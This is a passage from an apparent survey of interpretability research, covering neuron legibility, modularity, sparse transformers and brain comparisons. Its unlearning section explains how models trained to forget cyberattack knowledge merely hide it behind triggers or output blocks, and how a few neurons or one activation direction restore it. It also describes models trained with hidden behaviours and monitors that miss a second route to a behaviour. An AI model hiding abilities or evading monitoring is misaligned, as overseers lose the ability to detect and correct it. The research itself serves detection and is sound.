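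In October, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to discover the best-known examples of superposition and now thinks they were misread. One was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a signal for cars appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. Cammarata found no later neurons that recovered the car signal from this combination, although researchers had assumed that they did. After ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, with no change to its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

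In language models, Cammarata considers a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, because they may serve different functions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these "poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of functions to neurons developing new uses from old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

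This example also shows how much the 90 per cent figure depends on judgement. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two unrelated functions. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single thing. He also acknowledges that the closer examinations used small samples.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested three related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feedforward networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The results were:

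- Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.
- Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. The researchers identified roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove a neuron and which later ones used its output.
- AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model that read a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

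The last test is fairly easy. The vague description "American places" would pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado, since random text seldom mentions American places. More impressively, the agents could use descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

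Whether these results apply to other models is less clear. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
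| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word of output. The share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues reported keeping, 7.8 per cent, leaves out an expert that is active for every token. Including that expert raises the share to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective.

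testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried, so it matters which texts researchers use to study the neurons. A description that fits ordinary text may fail in an unusual situation.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid part of this problem by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A feedforward neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The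 lens is imperfect because it averages over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards many of the noisy positions.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its output has one simple effect, which is to promote the word "John".

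In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry information from every layer, but not in the feedforward neurons, where the interference would add too much noise. If that is right, each side of the debate is correct about a different part of the model.

### Why a legible neuron is not yet a module

A part of a network can be legible, meaning that people can describe what it does, without being specialised for one task. The "John" neuron, which promotes one word, is easy to understand, but it is used in every task that needs that word, so it does not belong to a module for any one subject. Removing it to make a model forget about hacking would also damage what the model knows about the Bible.

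Most abilities also require many neurons. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had to change 44 to 273 neurons to make a model get a fact wrong in 15 of the 18 cases they tested. These neurons usually represented related concepts. When the researchers disabled those that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. The fact was readable but spread over many neurons that presumably serve other facts too.

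Researchers who can interpret individual neurons still have to group them into modules. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs a principled way to cluster them. Clustering brings back the earlier difficulties, because grouping neurons by their inputs, by their outputs or by their connections may produce different clusters.

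It is also hard to show that a group works alone and in all conditions. The groups in Béna and Goodman's small networks became more or less specialised from one moment to the next. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron associated with Colorado that also has a rare second role connected with tornadoes, which an experimenter could easily miss. A monitor that used this neuron to detect mentions of Colorado would occasionally raise a false alarm. Failing to detect a behaviour is more serious for safety, and this can happen when a network has two routes to the same behaviour and only one is monitored.

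### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Unlearning, a practical test of removal, retrains a language model so that it can no longer answer questions on a dangerous subject. The goal is the one Ngo had in mind, to remove one ability and keep the rest, though unlearning methods do not usually begin by finding a module.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines public models that others had trained to forget about cyberattacks. The standard test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and a model counts as "unlearned" if its score falls to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

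新智元 reports how they reached this conclusion. Instead of asking for a letter from A to D, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before. The researchers found two main ways in which training had hidden the answers:

- **A trigger:** text about cyberattacks sets off a disturbance in the model's internal activity. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked like this.
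- **A block near the output:** the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers suppress it. Four methods did this by making neurons that are active for all text 3 to 50 times as active, or even hundreds of times.

The hidden knowledge was sometimes easy to restore. In some of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier activity made suppressed answers rank first again. For two methods, removing one direction of activity raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

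A model with a trigger fails at questions about cyberattacks but still does well at everything else, which is the pattern researchers look for when they test a module by ablation. A selective loss after ablation can therefore come from blocking access to an ability that remains intact. Researchers can check for this by asking the questions in other ways, as Shone and Dunlap did, or by retraining the model. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, and accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from these returned to 88 per cent of its original level.

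Monitoring has gone better than removal. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also tested whether neurons help to reveal hidden behaviours. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 58 models trained to have such behaviours, such as believing a false fact or giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. 新智元 reports that the auditor succeeded 40 per cent of the time when it could see only the models' outputs, 61 per cent when it could also amplify the largest changes from that training, and 75 per cent when it had neuron readings as well.

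None of this required dividing the network into modules. The auditor compared each neuron before and after the hidden training, and a neuron can be a useful sign of a behaviour without being its only cause. Some large laboratories have shifted towards such uses. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down completely into understandable parts, but now focuses more on detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

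### Locating a function and explaining it

Researchers could find every part that a behaviour depends on and still not know how the network produces it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the usual methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely.

They used an exact simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might have mistakenly concluded that a transistor was specialised for Donkey Kong.

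A transistor that only one video game needs helps perform a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, which that game happens to require when it starts and the others do not. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, they form a perfect double dissociation, even though the chip has no part dedicated to either game.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel drawn on the screen had a particular brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, using a method related to PCA that allows no negative values. Some components closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them did not reveal how the chip processes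 information.

The chip has modules, and they are essential to how engineers understand it. Registers store numbers, a decoder interprets instructions, and an arithmetic unit adds. But engineers also know how each module's output depends on its input and how smaller circuits inside the module produce that output. Jonas and Kording write that knowing where a function is located is only the very first step towards this kind of understanding.

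One could object that starting a game is a poor choice of behaviour to study because it involves thousands of different operations. Jonas and Kording agree that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation. Researchers who study language models can come closer to isolating one operation by comparing minimal pairs of sums, which differ in only one detail. But the arithmetic neurons that Han and colleagues found only show where in the model the difference between two sums matters, and don't explain how the model adds.

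### Building modules in

Designers can try to make a network form parts that are easier to understand, instead of searching for modules after training. A penalty on wiring can produce visible groups, but in one network trained this way, all three groups were used for the same problem. Other designs more directly encourage separate functions or simpler connections.

Mixture-of-experts models already have separate parts, which designers introduced mainly for efficiency. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The study recorded how the router distributed different kinds of text and fixed its grouping of the experts before disabling any to see which abilities declined. According to its subtitle, the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves" in this test. Frequent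 use of an expert for one kind of text is a selective response, which does not prove a separate function in either a language model or a brain.

AlKhamissi and colleagues designed the experts in their Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners to specialise. The model, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, starts from an ordinary language model and adds four kinds of expert, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. The researchers first trained the experts on a small set of examples labelled by domain, then trained the whole model on general material. Disabling an expert substantially reduced performance on tests that needed its domain. Users could also change the model's style of reasoning by sending tokens to a particular expert. The model matched or outperformed comparable ones on reasoning benchmarks, so specialisation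 did not obviously make it less capable.

This design has other drawbacks. Someone has to choose the domains and label the first examples, so a dangerous ability that fits none of the four categories could end up anywhere in the network. Storing four experts also takes more memory than storing one. More importantly, each expert is itself a large neural network. Knowing that the logic expert solved a problem is useful for control but doesn't explain how the expert solved it, much as finding the chip's arithmetic unit would not explain how the chip adds.

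Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a network's computation easier to follow. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary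 as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely:

1. One neuron in the first layer becomes active for either kind of opening mark.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second.
4. That value makes the model predict a closing mark of the same kind.

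Another circuit determines whether a list is inside another list, and therefore how many brackets are needed to close it. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so this explanation predicts that the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations in this field have predicted a previously unseen failure, because most only describe what a network has already done.

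These circuits are not sealed modules. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses only 9, and some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code. The circuit was transparent because it had few enough parts and connections for a person to follow. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains many of the remaining weights one by one, which is not possible to the same extent in an ordinary model.

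Making a network's weights sparser without changing its size makes it less capable. Larger sparse networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the tasks were much simpler than the ones that worry people. Early experiments link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that the sparse model can help explain it, which may be a more efficient way to use the method.

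### Whether brains are easier to understand

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, have disagreed about whether brains or trained networks are easier to understand. One contributor, who had spent years studying the brain, argued that single brain cells are harder to interpret than artificial units, but that the brain as a whole is easier to interpret than an artificial network because it has modules. The substantia nigra, a structure deep in the brain, does a specific job in nearly the same place in every person and in other species. In an artificial network, a function could be anywhere, in several places at once, or somewhere else after retraining.

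The same contributor also argued that brains can rewire themselves only a little. If a neuron were the size of a house in San Diego, its output fibre might reach New York. Learning could move the end of the fibre a few doors along the street, but never to Washington. A person whose brain activity was being monitored could therefore learn to feel less fear, but probably could not feel the same fear while hiding it in another part of the brain.

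Others replied that artificial networks also have fixed wiring, and that changing connection strengths is enough to change what they do. One pointed out that the animals people consider intelligent tend to have more general-purpose tissue, such as the cortex, so there may be a limit to how modular a highly capable system can be. The first contributor answered that the cortex is far less flexible than this suggests. In their view, if half of an infant's prefrontal cortex were replaced by extra visual cortex, the cortex would not redistribute the work, and the child would grow up with excellent vision and poor planning.

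In a separate discussion of Ngo's essay, a critic questioned whether brains were a good guide to understanding artificial networks. Researchers can inspect all the parameters of a trained network, run it as often as they like, and calculate how any change would affect its output, none of which they can do with a human brain.

The case for brains is strong on location, because fourteen minutes of scanning can find several specialised regions in nearly anyone, and no comparable map would apply to every language model. The point about rewiring is weaker. Monkeys recovered within 500 trials after a parietal area was silenced, whereas a language model with fixed weights cannot reorganise until someone retrains it. However, the unlearning experiments show that a small change from retraining can hide an ability from the usual tests.

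Researchers have already explained some computations in trained networks in more detail than neuroscientists have explained any computation in the cortex, even in regions whose location and function they have known for decades. Gao and colleagues, for example, listed every connection their model needs to match a quotation mark. They also predicted when another model's bracket-counting circuit would fail, and confirmed the prediction.
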